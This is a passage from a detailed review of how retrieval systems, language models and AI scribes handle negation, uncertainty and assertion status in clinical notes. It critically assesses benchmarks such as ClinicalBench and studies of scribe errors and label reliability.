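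One reason is that embedding models learn to group texts by subject, and a report that rules out pneumonia is still about pneumonia. Another is that changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. In the test sentences Frias (2026) used in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, about 72% of the distinct words in an original and its reversal appeared in both, compared with 6% for an original and its full rewording. Two instructions that matched except that one began "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. A safety check meant to detect changed instructions missed all 56 changes of meaning because it flagged only cosines below 0.60, and the lowest was 0.83.

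Embedding models do detect some negation, though. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. The two best of nine set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These tests used only ten sentence pairs of each kind. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trains embedding models further on examples of negation and hedging to strengthen this ability.

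A search that treats "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" as similar can be useful. If a doctor asks whether a patient has pneumonia, "no pneumonia on CT" may be the passage the model needs, and a search that avoided negated passages would miss it. The similarity causes problems when the question depends on the difference. If the doctor asks when a scan first confirmed the pneumonia, the search could return five reports that rule it out, while the report that found it ranks sixth and never reaches the model.

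van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested whether search systems can tell such passages apart in general English. Each item has two passages that differ only in a negation and two questions, one for each passage. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Guessing would score 25%, but a system that ignores the negation scores zero, because it ranks the same passage first both times.

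| System | Both questions right |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM, the best embedding model tested | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o, reading both passages | 70.1% |
| o3-mini, reading both passages | 77.3% |

Language models do better here than embedding models because they process the question and the two passages together, whereas an embedding model has to compress each passage into a vector before the question is available.

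A newer test on the same material separates finding a passage from ranking it. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 2,081 passages by vectors and by words. The right passage and its near-duplicate both appeared in the top ten for 2,547 of 2,736 questions, but the right one ranked higher only 52.3% of the time. When Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rescored the top 20 passages, that share rose to 77.5%.

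A good language model given ten passages will therefore often see both versions and can choose between them. But a real chart may mention pneumonia fifty times, so the important passage can much more easily fall outside the top ten.

### A score of 0.023 on contradictions

*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, March 2026) seems to show that dense retrieval handles negation very poorly, though it used no text from patients' notes. It tested five versions of a system for finding research abstracts that support or contradict a scientific claim, using 124 claims with supporting abstracts and 64 with contradicting ones.

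They scored the systems by mean reciprocal rank. A claim scores 1 if the first correct abstract is in first place, 0.5 if it is in second, 1/r if it is in position r, and 0 if the system finds none. The final score is the average over all claims. One dense system scored 0.023 on contradictions. A system would get that score if it ranked a correct abstract first for one claim and second for another, and found no correct abstract for the other 62.

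| System | Supporting abstracts | Contradicting abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and vectors combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Vectors, with 25 queries per claim and a scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Vectors, with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25, with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 0.023 score to vectors that can't distinguish negation, but its conclusion attributes it to "probabilistic miscalibration", meaning a problem with the scoring formula. The table supports the conclusion's explanation. Vectors scored 0.766 once the researchers added a filter that used NegEx patterns to keep only sentences with a negation cue. BM25 scored slightly lower with the same filter and only 0.109 without it.

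A worked example in the paper shows how the formula could go wrong. The claim was that a protein called ALDH1 is associated with better breast cancer outcomes, and the abstract reported that it "correlated with poor prognosis". A classifier compared the two texts in both directions. It gave a 0.99 probability of contradiction in one direction and 0.00 in the other, with almost the reverse for agreement. The formula averaged each pair to 0.50, subtracted half the agreement score and added a small bonus for a negation cue:

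> 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.267

The classifier had detected the contradiction almost perfectly, and the averaging then hid it.

The better scores may not carry over to larger collections either. The test used 5,183 abstracts. In a contest that covered about 30 million, the system with BM25 and the filter had an F1 of only 8.57 out of 100 for contradictions, which still ranked second among the teams. The contest used a different scoring method, so the size of the collection may not explain the whole drop.

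### Omissions in long charts

Dense retrieval looks better in tests on real charts. Cahoon and colleagues asked nine models 508 questions that a doctor might have when admitting a patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the questions and reference answers from the charts, and physicians checked them. Dense retrieval found at least as many of the reference facts as filling the model's input with the most recent notes did, and it used 69% less text. It also consistently beat BM25. Letting the model run its own series of searches did not improve the results further.

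Claude Opus 4.7 did best with recent notes, but included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts the models stated were faithful to the chart.

An answer can change a finding's assertion status by leaving something out, even if everything it says is in the chart. If it mentions a pulmonary embolism but not that it resolved ten years ago, the doctor may think the embolism is current. Cahoon and colleagues sort their questions by topic, by the age of the evidence and by whether the answer combines several sources, so their results don't show how often this happens.

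### ClinicalBench

ClinicalBench, which Stinard published in May 2026, sorts its 400 questions by assertion status. The questions concern 43 patients at a Boston hospital, 32 with two admissions and 11 with one. Four of the nine categories cover negation, uncertainty, conditional statements and family history. The other five cover time: what is current, what is past, which event came first, how long something lasted, and what changed between admissions.

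Many of the paper's comparisons use a baseline called "LLM alone", in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.8%. This score doesn't measure how well the model reads a chart, because the model saw the question but none of the patient's notes. It could only guess or decline to answer, and the scoring program normally counts declining as wrong.

The most useful result for that purpose is Claude Opus 4.6's score of 59.2% when given all of a patient's notes in date order. Opus 4.6 is older than the best models of December 2026, and the scores are much less reliable than they look. The table therefore includes two results from an audit in which Stinard, an emergency physician, checked 120 of the questions: the share of reference answers that were wrong or incomplete, and how often the scoring program agreed with the physician about whether a model's answer was correct.

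| Category | Questions | Score with all notes | Defective reference answers | Scorer agreed with physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 110 | 85.5% | 50% | 70% |
| Sequence | 40 | 82.5% | 50% | 58% |
| Historical | 50 | 62.0% | 63% | 50% |
| Family history | 30 | 56.7% | 30% | 35% |
| Change | 30 | 56.7% | 100% | 67% |
| Conditional | 20 | 45.0% | 45% | 35% |
| Duration | 30 | 43.3% | 35% | 60% |
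| Uncertainty | 40 | 35.0% | 60% | 55% |
| Current state | 50 | 18.0% | 57% | 57% |
| All | 400 | 59.2% | 56% | 54% |

The audit figures for single categories are rough, since the one for negation is based on only ten ratings. The physician did not rate the answers that Opus gave with all the notes, so the agreement figures come only from the condition with no notes and from a system with stored labels.

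### What the scoring program counted

The program searches each answer for certain words. For uncertainty, family history and conditional questions, it doesn't compare the answer with the reference. An answer to a conditional question counts as correct if it contains a word such as "if", "pending" or "depending", even when the answer is wrong about the patient. The scores of 35.0%, 56.7% and 45.0% in these categories therefore measure how often Opus used the expected words.

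The program grades answers to current-state questions by looking for words such as "current", "active" and "present". "Not found in current records" passes even when the reference answer is that the disease is active, while a correct "Yes, she has hypertension" would probably fail. Opus scored 26.0% on these questions without any notes and 18.0% with all of them. Reading the chart is unlikely to have made the model worse than guessing, so the 18.0% mostly seems to reflect its choice of words, though current conditions may well be hard to identify in a chart full of copied text.

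Even the high score for negation is doubtful. Stinard also tested a lookup program with no language model, which answered more than 98% of the questions with "No relevant knowledge graph edges found". It scored 99.1% on negation, better than any language model, because the scorer accepted the "No" at the start of that message as a correct answer.

Across the 240 answers in the audit, the scorer was too strict 97 times and too lenient 13 times. Opus may therefore have read the charts better than 59.2% suggests, but there is no way to tell by how much.

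Software wrote the reference answers from the notes, and Stinard corrected 54 of them before the main tests. The most common cause of the remaining defects was a faulty assertion label, the kind of error the benchmark was meant to detect. The software labeled the heart failure in "history of heart failure" as resolved, and the swelling in "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as uncertain, when only its cause was. In eight questions, it assigned a disease from the family history section, such as colon cancer, to the patient.

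### Storing labels with the facts

Stinard built ClinicalBench to test EpiKG, a system that extracts facts from the notes and stores them in a knowledge graph, a network that links a patient to conditions, drugs and other facts. Each fact has dates and an assertion label from the rule-based classifier described earlier. To answer a question, the system finds the related facts and gives them to the language model along with passages from the notes.

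Labels alone are not enough for questions about time, so the full system also selects facts by type of question:

- For current conditions, it keeps facts labelled as current or with no end date.
- For past conditions, it keeps facts labelled as past. It also marks a condition as resolved if it appears in an earlier admission but not in the latest one.
- For changes, it compares the facts from one admission with those from the next.
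- For most other questions, it uses the ordinary search.

The rule for past conditions is risky. If a patient with heart failure comes in with a broken wrist and the notes from that stay don't mention the heart, the system would record the heart failure as resolved.

The next table shows Opus 4.6's scores as Stinard added each part. In the "automatic" column, a program predicted the type of question from its wording. In the last column, the system used the benchmark's own category for the question.

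| Category | Facts without labels | Labels added | Labels and automatic selection | Labels and known question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 66.4% | 89.1% | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| Uncertainty | 37.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Conditional | 30.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Family history | 43.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Current state | 54.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Historical | 42.0% | 12.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
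| Sequence | 55.0% | 10.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Duration | 56.7% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Change | 20.0% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 96.7% |
| All | 50.0% | 46.2% | 60.2% | 68.5% |

Adding labels raised the negation score by 23 points, as might be expected when the model receives lines such as "Absent: pneumonia". But it cut the sequence score from 55% to 10%, so labels can evidently interfere with questions about something else. When asked which of two events came first, the model tended to list their labels instead of putting them in order. It also took "history of depression" to mean that the depression was over.

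With automatic selection, the overall score was 60.2%, compared with 59.2% for giving Opus all the notes, a difference of four questions out of 400. The program that guessed the question type was right for only 20% of the questions that needed special treatment. The score of 68.5% required each question's benchmark category, which a real system wouldn't have because doctors don't label their questions that way.

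Even that higher score depends on two doubtful categories, the current-state and change questions. Without them, the system that knew the question type got 210 of 320 right, and Opus with all the notes got 211. The wording of the answers strongly affected the current-state scores. On change questions, every reference answer in the audit was defective, often because drugs given in hospital were confused with drugs prescribed at discharge. The scorer passed all 15 of the system's change answers in the audit, but the physician rated none of them fully correct.

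It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from selecting facts. Sequence questions get no special selection, yet their score rose from 10% to at least 55%. The program that guessed question types recognised no historical questions, but the historical score was still 60%, the same as when the system knew the type. The full system also gives the model different instructions for different types of question, which may account for part of the gain. Some of the differences are noise, because negation, sequence and duration questions get the same treatment in the last two columns but their scores differ by 6 to 8 points between the two.

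When Stinard gave the full system all the notes as well, its current-state score fell from 70% to 24%. Old statements in the notes may have misled the model, or the model may have stopped using the format needed to score points.

Stored labels did better against ordinary retrieval. Dense retrieval scored 50.8% and TF-IDF 52.0%, both well below the 60.2% for automatic selection, although the scorer's bias towards the labelled system's wording may explain some of the gap. On negation, dense retrieval scored 76.4% and TF-IDF 71.8%, so any harm from opposites being close together in vector space wasn't enough to put dense retrieval behind a plain word search.

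### The experiencer test

In a separate test, Stinard corrected the system so it kept the experiencer with each stored fact. The family history score rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, or from 19 to 22 of 30 questions. Scores also rose slightly for uncertain, historical and current conditions, and the overall score rose from 68.2% to 70.2%.

These figures can't be compared with those in the tables, because they come from an earlier version of the scoring program. The labelled system without selection scored about 70% under that version and 46.2% under the later one, so changes to the scorer can matter more than changes to the system. The gain on family history is plausible, since the model needs to know whose disease it is, but three extra correct answers are weak evidence of its size.

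### What the physicians thought

Stinard designed the benchmark, built the system, produced the first reference answers and carried out the audit. Stinard also founded Sulci.ai, a company that is exploring products based on the technology. The paper discloses all this. The questions, answers and scoring program are public, but the system is not.

Two outside physicians, one with more than 20 years of experience and one still in training, also rated answers to 50 of the questions. They didn't know which answers came from the full system and which came from Opus without notes. Both physicians rated the answer correct for 12 of the 50 questions without notes and for 23 of the 50 with the full system. This 22-point difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 32 points. Stinard made this comparison the study's main result only after seeing the data,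 when a reviewer objected that the original main result depended too much on the author's own work.

The two physicians saw the answers very differently:

| Physician | Correct without notes | Correct with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Senior physician | 12 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Resident | 32 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

The resident accepted 32 answers from a model that had no information about the patient, partly because the resident rarely used the "partially correct" rating and tended to count borderline answers as correct. Some of the answers given without notes may also have been sensible general advice or reasonable statements that the information was missing. When partially correct answers counted as correct, the difference in the majority vote of all three physicians, including Stinard, shrank from 24 points to 12 and was no longer statistically significant.

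The outside physicians' ratings suggest that a model answers questions about a patient better when it has information about that patient. The physicians didn't rate answers from ordinary retrieval or from Opus with all the notes, so their ratings can't show whether the stored labels helped.

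## Notes and summaries written by AI

AI scribes, also called ambient AI, now draft some clinical notes by listening to consultations. The clinician should then check and sign the draft. About 40% of UK GPs say they have used one, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that 27 different scribes are in use in England's health service. If a scribe records a denied symptom as present, even a system that reads the note perfectly will conclude that the patient has the symptom.

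### How a consultation becomes a note

An AI scribe uses speech recognition to turn audio into a transcript, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan.

Writing a note from a conversation is harder than shortening a written note. In "denies chest pain", the negation is next to the condition, but in a conversation the doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers "no", sometimes after a digression. Doctors also think aloud and change their minds. Tests and treatments have a status too, since a doctor can propose an ECG (a heart tracing), order it, perform it or decide against it.

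Here are five ways the status can change, with invented examples:

| In the consultation | In the draft note | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The patient says "no fever", but the software misses the "no" | "Fever" | absent to present |
| The doctor asks about weight loss, and the patient talks about something else | "Weight loss" | unknown to present |
| The doctor says "we might do an ECG" | "ECG performed" | proposed to done |
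| The patient says "my mum had a stroke" | "PMH: stroke" | someone else's to the patient's |
| Nobody mentions night sweats | "Denies night sweats" | never discussed to absent |

The first error happens during speech recognition and the others usually during drafting. Speech recognition makes many other mistakes, but most don't affect assertion status, which changes only when the lost or altered word is a cue. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products and found that four often repeated or dropped words in transcripts without changing the overall content. A misheard drug name is dangerous, but it isn't an assertion error.

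AI scribes don't reliably correct mistakes made before they draft the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes in simulated consultations with an interpreter. Of the interpreter's 20 errors, one scribe carried 11 into the note and the other carried 12. When the interpreter misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated the error in 8 of 10 cases and the other in all 10.

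### Negation errors in notes by GPT-4

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts negation errors separately from other mistakes. The team ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 consultation transcripts. Most of the consultations were mock appointments between real clinicians and actors. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 worked from the transcripts, so the study doesn't test speech recognition.

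Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The researchers call these hallucinations and divide them into four types:

| Type | Meaning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The information isn't in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | The note negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
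| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

Negation errors therefore made up 29% of the hallucinations, or about one for every eight notes. Most were in the plan and contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. Some may have reversed an instruction, such as whether to keep taking a tablet, rather than the status of a condition.

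Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. The 44% covers all four types of hallucination, so the share for negation errors alone may differ, but they considered negation errors the most concerning type. A reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which of two contradictory statements is true.

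The overall rate of 1.47% combines different experiments, so it doesn't describe any single scribe. In one experiment, GPT-4 broke the transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from the list. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Perhaps the list separated some answers from their questions, but the researchers don't break down that experiment's errors by type.

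GPT-4 made fewer major errors with a prompt that required it to include all important negations and mark each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. Compared with an earlier structured prompt, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 over 25 notes. The new prompt also differed in several other ways, and a drop from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. Still, asking for the status explicitly takes little effort, and the "unknown" label gives the model an alternative to guessing.

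All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes an AI scribe, and the first prompts they tested came from its product. They also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. An independent group would need to repeat that comparison before anyone used it to argue that AI scribes are safer than doctors.

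### Three commercial scribes on 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence on commercial products. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed scribes, which they call A, B and C, mostly in August 2026. The vendors gave no version numbers.

The consultations were all simulated. There were 57 mock UK appointments with actors, 45 US visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote, 30 of which contained deliberate traps. Scribes B and C worked from recordings, while A worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation. In total, the scribes produced 565 notes.

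Language models did the counting:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, under an instruction to reject it if that was "at all defensible".
3. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed.

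After this, 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Two searches could report the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Many of the findings have nothing to do with assertion status, such as invented patient names and missing diagnoses. The researchers sorted most of the findings into 17 groups, and six of these mainly concern status:

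| Error | Example | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned test recorded as done | An ECG that reception still had to arrange | 32 | 11 |
| Advice or negative answer that never occurred | The doctor asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded the advice as given | 20 | 8 |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | A grandmother's breast cancer recorded as the mother's | 18 | 1 |
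| Symptom wrongly recorded as denied | Swelling and redness in a patient with inflamed knees | 16 | 4 |
| Options recorded as orders | A choice between two antibiotics recorded as two prescriptions | 14 | 4 |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | A thumb splint | 11 | 1 |

Together these are 111 findings, or 18% of the total. The number of consultations is a better guide than the number of findings to how widespread each error is. For example, all 18 findings about the wrong relative come from one scribe's note on one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often. None of the groups consists of relatives' illnesses attributed to the patient.

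In the splint case, a doctor in a simulated visit proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately said "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and scribe B made the same kind of mistake. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors. The first mention of the splint has no negation cue, and only the next remark shows that the doctor had rejected it. A scribe therefore has to revise the status of an earlier mention, which a system that labels one sentence at a time can't do.

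The table leaves out 42 findings in which scribes wrote up a telephone call as though the doctor had examined the patient. These errors concern the source of the information, since a rash is labelled "present" whether the patient describes it or the doctor sees it. The table also leaves out a serious case from the group on allergies and medication. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. In a real emergency, that could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

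### Why the count of status errors is probably low

The strict checking in the study by Fox and colleagues removed some kinds of status error much more often than others:

| Kind of error | Candidates checked | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Denial recorded as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

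The checkers could confirm a reversed denial by comparing two sentences. To decide whether a note made a plan sound too definite, they had to judge how firm the doctor had been, and they were instructed to reject anything that might be a reasonable inference. The last row also includes lost hedges, which were common in other tests of models rewriting clinical text.

The count can miss genuine errors. In one case, a doctor had explained that a rash that doesn't fade under pressure can be a sign of meningitis. The patient's rash did fade, but the note said the patient had the kind that doesn't, which turned a hypothetical condition into a present one. The models rejected this candidate error, but a clinician with no other role in the study judged it genuine and critical.

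The result depended largely on how strict the instruction was. When Claude Opus 5 rechecked a sample under a lenient instruction, it kept 79.0% of the candidates instead of 9.3%, and 97% of the notes had at least one error instead of 28%. Neither figure is the true error rate. The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, although they used none of its commercial products in the count. They had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so the study can't show whether scribes make more status errors than doctors.

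### Summaries of emergency visits

Models can also change assertion status when they summarise a written note. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) evaluated summaries that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo (June 2023 versions) wrote from the doctor's note for each of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary.

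They separated inaccuracies, which contradict the note, from hallucinations, which have no basis in it, and omissions. Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% had an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission. Status errors would mostly count as inaccuracies, because the correct status is in the note. At least five of GPT-4's ten inaccuracies fit that description:

- A negative result on HINTS, a set of eye tests for patients with vertigo, became positive.
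- An abnormal CT scan of the pelvis became normal.
- A painkiller that the doctor had ordered but the patient never received became a treatment given.
- Two summaries presented an interim plan as the final one. In one of these, the patient was still waiting for blood tests and psychiatric advice according to the summary, although the doctor had already judged the patient safe to go home.

Status errors were much rarer than omissions in this study, at about one in every 20 summaries. Some of the hallucinations resulted from the study's design. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect privacy. One of these cases produced the most dangerous error in the study, a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient with migraine.

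Other recent evaluations rarely count status errors separately. In a 2024 pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 notes for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. A false denial could count as a hallucination, but a planned test recorded as done has no obvious category. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated conversations and found incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). A reversed denial and a wrong drug name would both count as incorrect under those categories.

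*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) lists errors in enough detail to identify those that changed an item's status. In simulated interviews about medication, a scribe with video got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Most of the errors were in details such as drug names, strengths and dates of birth. One clearly changed the status, recording an allergy to prawns as "nil known".

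### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began its research after people reported errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and on experiences sent in by another 44 people. Several of these 44 had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who works in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary, and the hospital called it a typo.

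The Next Web, citing the Guardian, describes what appears to be the same case. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of damage to the nerves' protective covering. The summary left out "null", so the patient appeared to have a kind of damage found in multiple sclerosis. "Null" is a rare way to negate a finding, which may have made it easier to omit, but it isn't clear from the report whether the word was lost in speech recognition or in drafting.

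The other errors in that report are of different kinds. One scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one, and another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These stories show that status errors reach patients, but they can't show how often, because people chose whether to send them in. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Patients also can't be relied on to catch errors. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 poll respondents with a recent appointment were not aware of a scribe being used, either because there wasn't one or because nobody told them.

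### How much clinicians catch

Hospitals and vendors rely on the clinician who signs the note to correct it. Review helps with speech recognition errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on scribes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked speech recognition notes. But those notes often contain odd words that attract attention. An invented "denies night sweats" looks normal in almost any note, and a reviewer will notice the error only by remembering that nobody asked about night sweats.

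Clinicians vary widely in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of UK GPs that included 141 scribe users, 44% of the users reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Of the users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of it and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Some of those who corrected little may have had better drafts. The GPs also reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, where a scribe has more chances to attribute an illness to the wrong person.

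Part of the problem is the time it takes clinicians to edit a draft, which averaged 4.5 minutes in simulations that *For the record* cites. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that busy clinicians check less carefully once the notes seem good enough. If so, a more accurate AI scribe could make each remaining error more likely to go uncorrected.

Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been trivial or wrong, so the gap doesn't prove that the clinicians missed three-quarters of the errors. Fox and colleagues' own two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 errors they were shown. That suggests doctors recognise an error when someone points to it, or tend to agree with whoever flags one, but it doesn't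 show that they would have found the errors themselves.

None of these studies measures how often clinicians catch status errors in particular. Researchers could measure this by inserting known errors into drafts, such as a false denial or a planned test marked as done, and counting how many remain after doctors sign. The result would probably depend on how soon after the visit they sign. A doctor who reads the draft right after the visit should remember switching the patient from a splint to a brace, but may not after seeing 20 more patients.

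An error in an AI-written note can spread once the note is signed. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that clinicians copy text from signed notes and that other software summarises, codes and rereads it. If a note wrongly records an ECG as done, a model that later answers questions from the chart could read the note correctly and still repeat the error, and the patient might never get the test.

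## How far the scores by category can be trusted

A low score in one category can result from the model misreading the notes, wrong reference labels, ambiguous sentences or a small sample. Few published tests separate these causes.

### How well people agree on the labels

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the matches two people would get by chance:

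> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Annotators seem to find it harder to agree on when something happened than on whether it happened. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026), two experienced researchers labelled 160 notes from an English mental health trust. Their agreement (κ) was 0.86 on whether the patient had self-harmed, but 0.71 on whether the self-harm was recent, more than 90 days old or impossible to date.

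For rare classes, there may be too few cases even to measure agreement. *Evaluation of a Concept Mapping Task Using Named Entity Recognition and Normalization* reports agreement on ten documents, with an F1 of 0.95 for disorders and 0.67 for past procedures. For family history, agreement could not be calculated under a strict matching rule and was 1.00 under a looser one, which suggests that there were few cases. The Italian research institute FBK checked agreement for its E3C collection of clinical texts on six documents totaling about 2,000 words.

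The choice of annotator also matters. Two students labelled negation and uncertainty in *The BioScope corpus*, a collection of biomedical texts, and the one with little experience of text analysis agreed with an expert considerably less than the other did.

*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on who labelled the notes. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each read 100 notes and marked which of 17 kinds of symptom the patient had. The student marked hyperreflexia (overactive reflexes) in one note and the neurologist marked it in five others, so they agreed only on the 94 notes that neither had marked. Chance agreement was 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.941, so κ was about −0.02. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, marked hyperreflexia in six notes.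 Its κ was −0.02 against the student's labels and 0.90 against the neurologist's. A researcher with only the student's labels would have concluded that the model couldn't recognise hyperreflexia.

### Errors that come from the labels

van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, tested three programs on 12,419 medical terms, of which annotators had marked 1,748 as negated. One program used rules in the style of ConText, one was a biLSTM (an older kind of neural network), and one was RobBERT, a Dutch encoder related to BERT. The researchers then sorted every error by its likely cause.

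They put 20–25% of the errors down to wrong reference labels, speculation by the clinician (as in "no eczema after all?") or ambiguous grammar. The counts for each program show a wider range:

| Program | F1 on negation | All errors | Wrong label, speculation or ambiguity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.857 | 520 | 89 | 17% |
| biLSTM | 0.913 | 252 | 67 | 27% |
| RobBERT | 0.944 | 194 | 75 | 39% |

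The best program made far fewer ordinary mistakes than the rules did, but the number of disputed cases was similar. As programs improve, disputed labels may therefore account for a growing share of their remaining errors. RobBERT's F1 was already about as high as the agreement between annotators (0.90 to 0.94), and van Es and colleagues think it was close to the limit for this dataset.

The differences between the rows are less certain than they look, because a different person reviewed each program's errors. When reviewers classified the same errors, their agreement was only κ = 0.48. The reviewer of the rule-based program never chose "ambiguity", while the reviewer of the biLSTM chose it 32 times. The reviewers also couldn't find cases where a program repeated an annotator's mistake, since these counted as correct.

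### Correct answers counted as false positives

In the multiple sclerosis study, GPT-5.2 reported 83 findings that were not in the reference labels. Hier and colleagues went back to the notes to check these apparent false positives.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model was probably right | 45 | "Spastic paraparesis" counted as weakness and spasticity |
| It missed a negation, or that a symptom had resolved | 16 | "No ataxia" counted as ataxia |
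| It relied on weak evidence | 12 | A waiting list for a therapist counted as a psychiatric symptom |
| It took a past finding as current | 6 | "Depression in past" |
| It inferred a symptom from a drug | 4 | A baclofen prescription counted as spasticity |

GPT-5.2 marked symptoms as present 345 times, and 262 of these matched the reference labels, a precision of 76%. If the 45 probable matches were also correct, precision would be 89% (307 of 345). When a model finds a symptom that annotators overlooked, it is counted as a false positive, so measured precision can be too low for a thorough model.

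The 89% is probably too high, however. The reviewers could see the evidence the model had cited, which may have made its answers more persuasive. They also reviewed only its apparent false positives, so their corrections could raise precision but not lower it. They didn't review its 22 apparent misses or look for shared mistakes among the 262 matches.

The 16 negation errors are still a weakness, and they are the largest group among the 38 answers that reviewers didn't consider probably right. Hier and colleagues don't report how many negated symptoms the notes contained, so the rate of negation errors is unknown.

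Other benchmarks have similar problems with their labels. Many of ClinicalBench's reference answers are defective, and the two people who checked Du and colleagues' uncertainty labels agreed only moderately on which were right (κ = 0.61).

### What a few cases can show

Even with perfect labels, a small category gives an imprecise score. On ClinicalBench's 20 conditional questions, Claude Opus 4.6 with all the notes got 9 right according to the scoring program, or 45%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with such a result. For a share p of n cases, it is

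> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.45 and n = 20, this becomes (0.546 ± 0.238) / 1.192, or about 26% to 66%. The model might fail on three-quarters of such questions or get two-thirds of them right.

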